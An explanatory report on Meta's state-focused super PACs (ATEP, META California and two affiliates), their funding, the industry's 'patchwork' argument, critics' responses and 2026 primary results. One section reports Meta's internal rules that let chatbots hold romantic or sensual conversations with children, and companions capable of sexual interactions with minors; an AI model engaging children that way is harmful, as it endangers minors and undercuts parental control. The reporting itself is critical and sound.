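# Reactions to Meta's American Technology Excellence Project from lawmakers and AI safety advocates

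## What is the American Technology Excellence Project, and what does Meta say it is for?

The American Technology Excellence Project (ATEP) is a political committee that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched on 23 September 2025. Meta gave it an initial $45 million to help elect candidates for state office who favour the AI industry. State lawmakers, AI safety groups and consumer advocates criticised the launch, and much of the argument since has been about whether money on this scale frightens legislators away from regulating AI.

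ATEP is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It can pay for advertisements or leaflets that praise one candidate or attack another. Corporations as well as individuals may fund it, according to the trade news site CIO Dive. This matters to a company like Meta because US law bars corporations from giving to candidates for federal office, and only some states let them give to candidates for state office.

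The label "super PAC" fits ATEP a little loosely, because the best-known super PACs work on federal elections and register with the Federal Election Commission, while ATEP works on state elections. Meta describes it as a Section 527 organisation, after the part of the tax code that gives tax exemption to groups whose main purpose is to influence elections. These groups generally report to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS's *Political organization filing and disclosure* page covers the two main forms, one that gives notice of a group's status and one that reports its contributions and spending. Much of what the public knows about ATEP's money comes from the second form.

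Super PACs usually pool money from many donors who share a candidate, a party or a cause. ATEP began with one donor, Meta, which set its aims alone. The nearest precedent is Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections, though it drew on several firms that had to agree on what they wanted. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake amassed a very large fund, used it against candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules, and supported allies in both parties. The watchdog group Public Citizen regards the committees that copied this method as a new kind of committee.

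### The launch

The announcement went first to a news outlet, and Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* reported it the same day. Brian Baker, a longtime Republican strategist, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, run the committee. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had earlier hired Baker to improve relations with Republicans, according to Quartz. The committee uses consultants from both parties because it plans to back candidates from both, since a company that wants friendly legislators in many states will face Republican majorities in some and Democratic majorities in others.

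Meta spokesperson Rachel Holland told Axios that the company was putting "tens of millions" into the project. At launch, she could not say which states would come first, and Meta had not decided how many people the committee would employ.

Meta focused on the states because AI law was being made there. Colorado had passed a comprehensive AI law in 2024, most states had restricted deepfakes in some form, and in 2025 the legislatures of California and New York approved bills on the largest AI models and on companion chatbots. Jenkins (2025), in *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules*, cites a count by the law firm Orrick of 163 state laws that bear on AI directly or indirectly. Congress had passed no general AI law. AI companies had supported a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip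 it from the budget bill. At least for a time, the companies had to deal with fifty legislatures. "D.C. is not the sphere of influence for AI policy anymore," Alla Valente, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CIO Dive. Axios noted that bills often pass much more easily in statehouses than in Congress.

### Meta's case

Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, made the main argument in a written statement at ATEP's launch, describing "a growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations that threaten homegrown innovation and investments in AI". *Patchwork* is the industry's word for AI rules that differ from state to state. The argument is that a company offering one product nationwide must satisfy every state's rules at once, so each new law adds costs, even if it is reasonable on its own, and conflicting laws add more. Rice concluded that state lawmakers are "uniquely positioned"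 to keep the United States ahead in technology, and that Meta would therefore support candidates who "embrace AI development, champion the U.S. technology industry" and defend American leadership abroad.

The second argument concerns China. Holland said that poorly crafted state proposals, of which there had been 1,100 in 2025 alone, could hurt the United States in its AI race with China. Baker made the same point without naming a rival, saying that the United States needs state legislators who will "champion our tech future, not cede it to global adversaries". As Meta presented it, this argument is weaker than the first. It holds only if state rules would slow American developers enough to matter in an international contest, and none of the launch statements that Axios and CIO Dive quoted estimates the delay or names a bill that would cause one.

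Holland also listed what the committee would work for:

- promoting and defending US technology companies and American leadership in technology;
- advocating for AI progress;
- putting parents in charge of how their children use online apps and AI.

ATEP's goal of "putting parents in charge" corresponds to Meta's lobbying on child safety. On its page about political engagement, Meta complains of another "patchwork", this time of child safety laws, and asks for legislation that would make app stores verify a user's age and get a parent's approval before a child downloads an app. Parents might well welcome such a law, but it would place the duty to check ages on companies other than Meta, mainly Apple and Google, which run the main app stores in the United States. ATEP's purpose therefore reaches beyond AI, and a candidate's position on social media and children could matter to the committee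 as much as a position on AI models.

On the same page, Meta says it supports candidates whose positions fit its "public policy views and business interests", and that it makes no contribution in the expectation of receiving something in return. On AI, it asks for "smart regulation" and "a shared commitment to innovation and safety", but does not say there which existing state laws, if any, meet that description.

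### What the 1,100 bills are

Sources differ on how they describe the main number in Meta's case. Axios, paraphrasing Holland, reported 1,100 "tech policy proposals". In a statement to CIO Dive, Meta cited more than 1,100 "AI-related" bills. Jenkins gives nearly 1,100 AI bills and credits the count to MultiState, a government affairs firm that tracks legislation for clients. Meta's figure is so close to MultiState's that it very probably comes from there, in which case "AI-related" is the right description and "tech policy" is too broad.

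Some of the 1,100 "AI-related" bills that Meta cited as a threat to innovation would have helped Meta. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), which put the total at 1,136 by late November, defines the category broadly. It counts bills that would set up a task force to study AI, bills on self-driving cars and facial recognition, and budget items for teaching people to use AI. It also counts measures the industry tends to like, such as incentives for AI investment, "right to compute" bills and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under relaxed rules. When New York's two chambers introduce matching versions of one bill, MultiState counts both.

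Most of the rest would not have affected a company like Meta either. Of the 136 bills that had become law by that November, MultiState found only 26 that place specific requirements on private companies that build or use AI systems. Sixty-five dealt with deepfakes, mostly by penalising the people who make or spread them, and 19 applied only to public bodies. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* gives final figures for the year of 1,208 bills and 144 laws. Twenty-eight of those laws, or about one for every 43 bills, place duties on private companies, and most of the 28 cover only one industry or use.

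Other trackers show a similar pattern. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which also counts broadly, had 1,033 bills for 2025, according to *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. More than a quarter of those bills concerned government use of AI or its use in health. The largest group in *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026), from the University of Florida's Public Utility Center, is 223 bills about how public bodies buy, use and oversee AI. For *The State of State AI* (2025), the Future of Privacy Forum tried to count only bills that could directly or indirectly affect private companies' development or use of AI. It found 210 bills in 42 states, around a fifth of Meta's number.

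This does not refute the patchwork argument, which depends on how much laws conflict and how much they demand, not on how many legislators file bills. A single law in a large state can change what a company does everywhere. MultiState classed four of the 2025 laws as broad duties on developers, three of them from California. One of the California laws, SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. New York passed its own safety law for such models by the end of the year. However, no state in 2025 enacted a broad law on algorithmic discrimination like Colorado's, and Colorado postponed its law to June 2026. In September 2025, a handful of laws placed binding rules on AI developers, and more were in prospect. Meta had reason to worry about further laws, but the 1,100 figure is a poor measure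 of how likely they were.

### The money and the four committees

IRS data published by ProPublica show that ATEP received $45 million on 24 September 2025, the day after its launch. The month before, Meta had announced another super PAC, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California (META California), for that state alone. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that META California received $20 million in 2025. The two sums make up the $65 million that press accounts give for Meta's whole effort, its largest investment in elections to date. The two committees returned $25 million of it to Meta in the summer of 2026.

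Two more committees followed. Forge the Future Project backs Republicans and was first active in Texas; Making Our Tomorrow backs Democrats and was first active in Illinois. An early version of Meta's political engagement page lists only ATEP and META California, which Meta described as "two newly formed" organisations. The version online in August 2026 lists all four.

A voter would learn little about the groups from either of the later names or from the official descriptions. The IRS records in ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* and ProPublica's *Making Our Tomorrow* give both groups the same purpose, "Support or oppose the election of state and local candidates," which mentions neither AI nor technology. A separate field in each record lists Meta Platforms, Inc. as a related organisation.

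ATEP funds both groups. It made two payments of $2 million each on 17 February 2026. Forge the Future Project took in $2.75 million in the first three months of that year, and Making Our Tomorrow has taken in about $2.8 million. An Illinois state filing, reproduced in Follow the Money IL's *Making Our Tomorrow*, shows that Meta Platforms also gave that committee $750,000 directly on 12 February. Since $2 million plus $750,000 is $2.75 million, each group probably received most of its money through ATEP and the rest from Meta itself. If so, Meta spent slightly more than $65 million. The filing also lists a Brian Rice of Washington as the committee's chair, the same name as the vice president who spoke for Meta when ATEP launched. Outside consultants may run the campaigns, but Meta has direct ties to the committees.

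### Leading the Future is a different organisation

Many reactions to Meta's spending also mention Leading the Future, and some treat the two as one effort. Leading the Future is a separate pro-AI super PAC network, and Meta is not among its announced backers. Its initial $100 million came from pledges by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI company Perplexity. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto lead the network. Vlasto previously worked on a similar effort for the cryptocurrency industry.

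| Committee | Initial money | Where it spends |
|---|---|---|
| ATEP | $45 million from Meta | State races nationwide, both parties |
| META California | $20 million from Meta | State races in California, both parties |
| Forge the Future Project | $2.75 million, mostly through ATEP | State and local races, for Republicans |
| Making Our Tomorrow | About $2.8 million, mostly through ATEP | State and local races, for Democrats |
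| Leading the Future | $100 million pledged by Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others | Federal and state races, both parties |

ATEP is easy to confuse with Leading the Future. By Jenkins's account, Meta announced its California committee one day after Leading the Future was announced, and ATEP followed about a month later. Both groups' lists of states included California from the start and soon included Illinois. Their language is also similar. When Leading the Future launched, Moffatt and Vlasto spoke of "economic growth, national security, and global leadership", and Rice's statement a few weeks later used similar terms.

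The practical difference is that Meta's four committees were set up for state and local races, while Leading the Future also enters races for Congress. There it has been opposed by Public First, a network that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Public First's donors include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The two networks' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote that state's AI safety bill and then ran for Congress. Sledge found that they spent $21.3 million for or against Bores in the Democratic primary.

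## What did AI safety groups, consumer groups and commentators object to?

Encode AI, a youth-led group that works on AI safety in the states and in Washington, responded within days of ATEP's launch. In a statement that Jenkins reported on 29 September 2025, Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of political affairs, spoke of "a modern day David v. Goliath" and described AI as "largely unregulated — contrary to what we're hearing from Meta about overregulation". Gandhi's claim about regulation has held up better than the David and Goliath comparison, which was about money.

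### Is AI under-regulated?

Gandhi's "largely unregulated" was a fair description of the law written for AI, since there was no general federal AI law and only a few state laws bound AI developers. But older laws also apply to AI companies. New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta under a consumer protection statute over children's safety on its platforms, and in March 2026 a Santa Fe jury ordered the company to pay $375 million, according to Fortune (2026). Such lawsuits come after the harm, though, and few states had a law like California's SB 53, which applies beforehand.

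Michael Kleinman, head of US policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had already argued that the industry was out of step with the public. Kleinman said Big Tech could buy all the super PACs it wanted, "but it can't buy trust". Kleinman said this after the August 2025 announcements of Leading the Future and META California, about a month before ATEP existed, though people often attach the line to ATEP.

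Jenkins mentions a poll the institute released in September 2025, which found strong support in both parties for AI safety rules. That poll cannot be Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the institute labels "September 2025", because interviews for that survey ran from 29 September to 5 October. For the later survey, the polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults online, reaching them by text message and through a panel. The firm weighted the sample to match the population and reports a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

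The institute published its own account of the results on 19 October as *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Three-quarters of adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, and they preferred oversight like that of pharmaceuticals to industry "self-regulation". A majority did not support developing human-level AI until someone could prove it safe and controllable. The wording probably increased support for regulation. Drug regulation is familiar and "self-regulation" is unpopular, so the contrast may attract people who would hesitate over a particular state bill and its costs. The survey also covered expert-level and superhuman systems, while most of the state bills that Meta complained about dealt with far more everyday subjects.

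Other polls had similar results, including one that tested support for regulation by presenting arguments against it. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults for that poll in July and August 2025. The program's director, Steven Kull, concluded that Americans are wary of government regulation but "clearly more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI".

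The poll most relevant to the dispute over ATEP came later, in June 2026, from a group that favours regulation. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that only 16% of 1,007 likely voters would bar states from regulating AI. Another 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and half would let them act until Congress passes federal rules. That last result partly fits Meta's position, because many voters seem content with an eventual single national standard, which is what critics of a patchwork of state laws want. But these voters don't want states to stop regulating before federal rules exist.

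The spending may still work. A voter who distrusts Meta may respond to an advertisement about crime or taxes, and a super PAC can defeat a candidate without mentioning AI. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November 2026. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Alex Bores, whom its side had spent heavily to support, also lost a primary.

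### How much money each side has

Encode launched its own PAC for California in July 2025. When Meta started ATEP with $45 million, Encode's PAC had about $120,000, mostly from individual donors.

Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the Public First network, works with three super PACs: Defending Our Values for Republicans, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, and Public First PAC for both. It had raised more than $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Refunds that summer cut Meta's whole effort to about $40 million. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded Public First Action, promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

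However, at most $60 million of the $80 million could go into elections, because $20 million of it came from Anthropic. Most observers had expected that money to pay for political advertisements until Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported in April 2026 that the company had ruled this out. Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million in July and stated that neither gift may be used to influence any federal, state or local election. Public First Action also spends on persuasion between elections. In July it announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives, according to Baeza Garcia's (2026) *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

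The figures in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) add up to about $2.1 million in cash for Public First Action's three super PACs at the end of June, compared with $31.5 million for Leading the Future. This somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the nonprofit can refill its super PACs and had passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy in that quarter alone. According to CNBC (2026), Public First Action had spent only $20 million of its $80 million by early July.

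Little of the money seems to have reached the races that Meta entered. In February 2026, Public First Action said it would back 30 to 50 candidates in state and federal races (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations*). That month it also prepared a questionnaire on AI policy for candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Axios does not list candidates for state legislatures, who would write the bills that worry Meta, among the recipients.

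By August the network was still spending mostly on federal races, apart from advertisements in the Florida governor's race, according to the *Arizona Capitol Times* article *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026). Tech Oversight, a group critical of large technology companies, counted more than $20 million in AI money in state races, according to the same article. Most of it came from Meta and Google.

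In Texas, the two sides mostly spent on different races. A Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries, including races for comptroller and the legislature, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reports, while Public First's super PACs spent on congressional primaries. Spending was even more lopsided in California, where Encode has its PAC. CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) found that technology interests supplied at least 20% of all contributions to outside groups spending on the state's legislative races. Gandhi's comparison still roughly describes a statehouse candidate's position, though it no longer describes the national contest, in which the safety side has less money than the industry but enough to pay for a serious campaign.

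ATEP is more open about who funds it than Public First Action. Meta's funding of ATEP is public. Federal election law does not require Public First Action to publish its donors, and as of April 2026 the group had disclosed only Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

### Meta's record on children

ATEP's stated aims include putting parents in charge of how their children use AI, which critics found hard to reconcile with Meta's own chatbots. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that had campaigned against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, raised the issue before ATEP existed. In the group's statement *Meta Launching Pro-AI PAC After Letting Bots Flirt with Kids* (26 August 2025), policy director Emily Peterson-Cassin criticised both META California and Leading the Future. Peterson-Cassin said Big Tech had "let AI flirt with minors"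 and was now spending millions on candidates "who will let them keep doing this". The statement also blamed Big Tech for a chatbot's replies to a suicidal teenager, but that chatbot was OpenAI's ChatGPT, so this part of the criticism does not concern Meta.

Peterson-Cassin's next statement does cover ATEP. On 2 February 2026, Politico reported that Meta had given $65 million to two super PACs, which matches its combined funding for ATEP and META California. Peterson-Cassin responded the same day in Demand Progress' *Zuckerberg Funds Pro-AI PACs After Letting Chatbots Flirt with Minors* (2026), accusing Zuckerberg of letting chatbots "have romantic conversations with minors" and then funding super PACs "fighting against state AI laws that could protect kids".

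Both statements are based on reporting by Reuters. In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal chatbot rules, a document of more than 200 pages that the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved. According to the Reuters report, carried in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though they forbade it to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

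Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and said that those policies prohibit content that sexualises children. He conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised document. Its defence is weak because it doesn't explain how several departments came to approve rules that contradicted company policy.

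Meta contested the later reporting much more firmly. According to internal documents from the New Mexico lawsuit, cited in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), Zuckerberg approved minors' access to chatbot companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* reports that two employees wrote in March 2024 messages that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. One message, quoted in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, said that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off".

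Meta accused New Mexico of picking documents selectively. Stone said that even those documents show Zuckerberg directing that "explicit AIs shouldn't be available to younger users". Daring Fireball's blog post *Meta's Response to Reuters Report on 'Romance AI Chatbots' for Teenagers* (2026) concedes that the filing contains employees' accounts of what Zuckerberg decided, not his own words, but adds that Meta still released the chatbots to teenagers.

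Peterson-Cassin's wording therefore goes further than the evidence about Zuckerberg personally, but the evidence on parental controls damages ATEP's message. Zuckerberg could have opposed explicit chatbots for minors and still refused to let parents turn the chatbots off. If the employees' account is right, he denied parents the kind of control that ATEP promises them.

In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times. The case accused Meta of misleading the public about safety and designing its apps to addict young users. The verdict does not resolve the dispute over who refused parental controls for chatbots.

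Peterson-Cassin assumed that the committees were fighting laws that "could protect kids", but named no such law and no candidate who opposed one. Meta supports some child safety legislation, notably its app store proposal. The votes of ATEP-backed legislators on chatbot bills would be much better evidence than anything in the New Mexico filing of whether ATEP's candidates would weaken protections for children.

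### One company under one man's control

Meta could have joined Leading the Future or shared the cost of ATEP with other companies. Nguyen (2025), in *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals*, asked campaign finance and AI policy specialists why Meta preferred to act alone. The Verge published the article on 16 September 2025, a week before ATEP's launch, so the specialists were all discussing META California.

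Rick Hasen, who teaches election law at UCLA, objected that the super PAC was a way for Zuckerberg, who controls Meta through its ownership structure, "to spend the company's money on his political choices". Google has no single majority shareholder who could dictate such spending. Elon Musk spent over $235 million of his own money on the 2024 elections, and Hasen noted that Zuckerberg could have used his own money too. Meta's other shareholders pay for the super PAC in proportion to their holdings and cannot outvote Zuckerberg.

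Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a group that works for stricter campaign finance rules, pointed out that Meta could add partners later. It would then give up the control it has as the only funder. Nguyen said a committee that answers only to Meta could attack a candidate whose support for AI favours Meta's competitors.

Dave Kasten, head of policy at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, explained Meta's approach more than he criticised it. He suggested that Zuckerberg had annoyed rival companies by trying to hire away their researchers, and might prefer to work alone: "attitudinally, that's how he rolls". Meta's past support for openly released AI models might also give it policy goals that other companies do not share.

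The point about control applies equally to ATEP. There is less evidence for Nguyen's fear of attacks on rivals, which the article presented only as a possibility. According to Anastasakos, Meta's committees concentrated in the 2026 primaries on states considering AI legislation or moratoriums on data centres, and Meta and its competitors probably have similar interests on those subjects. Nguyen was more accurate in expecting technology companies to take an interest in California's next governor. META California later spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee.

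Nguyen mentions that Airbnb had set up its own super PAC in New York City and that Uber had several, so Meta was not quite as unusual as the article's experts suggested when they called such PACs exceedingly rare. However, both companies have far fewer resources than Meta.

Brian Rice told The Verge that Meta would back candidates of either party who recognise California's role in AI, and that regulation from Sacramento "could stifle innovation". His answer did not address control. Meta added that it would decide, once the committee was running, who would choose the candidates.

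ATEP had few public defenders outside Meta and its consultants. The closest to one was Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson for Leading the Future, who argued against state-by-state AI rules in the *Arizona Capitol Times* article. Hunt was defending a policy that the two organisations share, not Meta's decision to pay for its own committee. A better defence would be that the critics' allies also take company money. Anthropic, which funds Public First Action, has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI too, though it has barred the group from spending its gifts on elections.

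That reply partly answers Encode and the Future of Life Institute, which object chiefly to what Meta's money is for, but not campaign finance reformers, who object to such money whatever its purpose. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic's donations alongside those of OpenAI and its investors, in a total of more than $180 million, and argues that a very small group of donors is drowning out ordinary voters. It mentions Meta only in passing. The group wants stricter disclosure and better enforcement of the rule that super PACs stay independent of candidates. Ultimately it wants to overturn the legal framework that lets corporations and billionaires spend without limit, which would end ATEP and Public First's super PACs in their present form.

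## How did state lawmakers and candidates respond?

State legislators who write AI bills had more at stake than the advocacy groups, because Meta's committees could fund campaigns to unseat them. Two of them, Vermont Democrat Monique Priestley and Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, responded within a week of ATEP's launch. "America wins on AI by earning public trust, not by steamrolling statehouses," they said in a joint statement that Jenkins reported on 29 September 2025.

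They were responding to three new super PACs: Leading the Future, META California and ATEP. As Jenkins quotes it, the statement defends states' right to write AI rules and promises "practical standards" that would help innovators and protect consumers. The quoted text does not name any of the PACs or object to corporate election money in general.

Priestley and Fiefia co-lead a task force on state AI policy for Future Caucus, a nonprofit that brings together younger legislators from both parties. The task force is a partial answer to Meta's patchwork argument. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes Fiefia acknowledging in October 2025 that there was concern about a patchwork, "but that's why we're coming together". If legislators borrow one another's standards, their laws will conflict less, though Meta would still face more rules than it does now.

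Fiefia and Priestley had both worked in the technology industry. Fiefia was a salesperson at Google and later managed a team that helped other companies use its early AI model, according to AP's *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI* (2026). In AP's account, Priestley's hardest fight with the industry was over a data privacy bill, which Vermont's governor vetoed. Of the state's 482 registered lobbyists, 166 weighed in on it. "It's like you're running around against an army of full-time lobbyists," said Priestley, who has another full-time job.

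Fiefia's first major bill, the Utah Digital Choice Act of 2025, probably affects Meta more than any AI bill would. It takes effect in July 2027 and requires social media services to let users move their data, including their web of contacts, to a rival service. His 2026 bill, HB 286, covered AI developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those earning at least $500 million a year would have had to publish a safety plan, and a child protection plan if minors were likely to use their popular chatbots. The bill would also have required reports of safety incidents within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue.

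HB 286 passed a Utah House committee without dissent but failed in the state Senate because of White House opposition. The White House wrote to the Senate majority leader on 12 February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable".

California Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal was much blunter about the money than Priestley and Fiefia. He told an event on children's online safety in early 2026 that it "scares the s**t out of me", in remarks that Politico reported and the blog Awesome Capital (2026) reposted. Lowenthal was worried about three groups with Silicon Valley money. Meta and Google set up one of them, California Leads, to support candidates for the state legislature; it is separate from META California. Billionaires fund the other two, Grow California and Building a Better California.

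Lowenthal, Priestley and Fiefia did not name ATEP in any of these remarks. That is not very surprising, since ATEP passed millions of dollars to committees with other names, and candidates in Texas and Illinois came across those names instead.

### Texas: one expensive loss and ten nominations

Meta's committees began spending in the two states in February 2026. In Texas, Forge the Future Project spent about $1.23 million supporting 12 Republicans before the March primary, based on amounts that Waltens, an editor at the conservative news site Texas Scorecard, lists from campaign finance reports.

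About $495,000 of that went to support Kelly Hancock, who lost the race for comptroller, the official who manages the state's finances. The loss was embarrassing for the committee, but it did little to change the politics of regulation because a comptroller has no vote on AI bills.

The other 11 candidates were running for the legislature. The committee spent about $520,000 on three Senate candidates, Trent Ashby, David Cook and Brett Ligon, and about $215,000 on eight House incumbents. The House sums ranged from nearly $38,000 each for Cole Hefner and Cody Harris to just under $9,000 for Janie Lopez. Ten of the 11 advanced to the November election and one still faced a special election in May, according to *Tech cash flows to Texas lawmakers debating data centers* (Lee, 2026).

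The spending is unlikely to have decided many of the 10 wins out of 11, because incumbents usually win their primaries and it averaged only $27,000 per candidate in advertising, mail and phone calls. The Senate money may have mattered more. Tiffany Muller, president of the campaign finance group End Citizens United, told Lee that outside money can do a lot in legislative races, especially in rural areas with small media markets.

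Meta had local reasons to want support in the Texas legislature. It is building three AI data centres in the state, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*, and legislative leaders had made data centres a priority for the 2027 session. Farmers and other rural landowners had complained about the data centres. "Everywhere we go, people are asking us about data centers," Republican state senator Phil King said at a hearing after the primary. Meta had not said publicly which Texas bills it wanted to pass or stop, so it is hard to tell how much of the money was aimed at AI rules and how much at land, water and electricity.

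### Illinois: one win in four

Making Our Tomorrow did worse. It spent about $750,000 on four Democrats in the Illinois House primaries of 17 March 2026. Only Paul Kendrick, who was seeking a Chicago seat, won; Adam Braun, Aja Kearney and the incumbent Jaime Andrade lost. IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard* called it "a dismal showing".

By 13 March, the committee had reported $561,000 of this, according to *Unprecedented independent expenditures in state races* (Miller, 2026). Kendrick had benefited from $230,000 and Braun from $172,000. So the committee must have spent or reported nearly $200,000 more in the last days of the campaign.

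Meta was one of several outside spenders, and it was not the largest in three of its four races. American Future, a committee funded by the betting company DraftKings, had spent $468,000 to help Braun, a former DraftKings lobbyist, $364,000 on Andrade's race and $291,000 on Kearney's. Seven of the ten candidates American Future backed won. The three who lost were Braun, Andrade and Kearney, all of whom Meta also backed. American Future did not back Kendrick, Meta's one winner.

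It is hard to tell from the results whether voters objected to Meta, because so much other money was spent in these races. In the race Andrade lost, for example, a third committee, fronted by the Chicago billionaire Michael Sacks, had spent $346,000 supporting Andrade and attacking a progressive opponent, Miguel Alvelo Rivera. Voters there who disliked outside money could have objected to any of several groups, not only Meta.

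Outside groups had spent $5.5 million on Illinois legislative races and the comptroller's race by 13 March, compared with a little over $500,000 in the legislative primaries two years earlier. Meta accounted for about a tenth of the $5.5 million.

### What the advertisements said

Meta promised to keep its Illinois campaign positive, Miller reports, while DraftKings was still sending negative mail in the last week. In Texas, too, Waltens records only spending in support of candidates. Meta's committee spent nearly all of that money through one consulting firm, FP1 Strategies, on digital advertisements, mail and phone calls.

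Waltens does not quote Meta's advertisements, and the best evidence about their content covers the industry as a whole. By August 2026 the Tech Oversight Project had collected more than 175 advertisements that AI super PACs ran for federal and state candidates, and its researchers told the *Arizona Capitol Times* that most do not discuss AI. According to *The Texas Tribune*, Leading the Future's Republican arm ran one for Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas, that called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". Meta's advertisements probably avoided AI as well, since they faced the same sceptical voters, but this is uncertain because the collection mixes several groups' advertisements.

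Waltens gives the Texas committee's name as "Forge the Future Project with Meta", so Meta did not hide its name entirely. A voter would learn far more from that name than from the one in the committee's federal tax records.

### Candidates who used the money as an issue

In Illinois, Demi Palecek, one of Braun's opponents in the 13th House District, made an issue of both Meta and DraftKings. The Chicagoland Journal's *Palecek Campaign Targets Braun Over Support from Gambling Interests* describes a press release in which her campaign said a "MAGA billionaire", Mark Zuckerberg, was supporting Braun through Making Our Tomorrow. "This is everything wrong with our politics," said Palecek, who refused corporate PAC money. Braun's campaign did not immediately respond.

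Palecek's reported complaint was about gambling companies, lobbying and Zuckerberg's politics, not AI. That made sense in a Democratic primary because Zuckerberg, as Anastasakos notes, had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and attended the inauguration. Meta could not avoid that association by funding a committee that backed only Democrats. Braun lost, but Palecek's attack may not have been the reason, since Braun also faced other opponents and the race drew far more money from DraftKings than from Meta.

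In February 2026, after the *New York Times* reported that Meta would spend $65 million, Reed Showalter, a Democrat running for Congress in Illinois, wrote, "We can't afford more corrupt politicians bought by Big Tech." Common Dreams (2026), which carried the remark, wrongly said that Making Our Tomorrow and Forge the Future Project would work on congressional races. The Illinois money went to state legislative races, as The Decoder reported, and the Texas money also went to state races.

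The mistake affects the meaning of Showalter's remark, because Showalter was running in the 7th Congressional District, where Meta's committee was not spending. Showalter was therefore criticising a company's influence on politics in general, rather than answering an attack or accusing a Meta-backed opponent. Other industries spent heavily in the district. The cryptocurrency group Fairshake put $2.5 million into opposing state representative La Shawn Ford, who still won the nomination.

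Fiefia went further than either of them and made AI a central theme of his campaign for the Utah Senate. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he attacked money from AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs". He defeated a sitting senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5% in the Republican primary on 23 June 2026. McCay had welcomed the failure of HB 286, telling AP that it "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business".

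Fiefia's work on AI and children clearly did him no harm and may have helped, but his victory had other possible causes. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026) reports that Fiefia attributed it to listening to voters, who he said talked mostly about the cost of living, "smart growth" and protecting children online. McCay blamed his defeat on high prices and his own bill to subsidise professional hockey in downtown Salt Lake City. Two other prominent Republican legislators, including the Senate president, lost on the same day.

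There is also no sign that Meta opposed him. Axios does not say which super PACs Fiefia had in mind, and Utah is not among the eight states that, according to the *Arizona Capitol Times*, received most of the AI money for state races. His win shows that a Republican could win while campaigning against the industry's money and the White House's position on AI, but not that he could have survived a large campaign by Meta.

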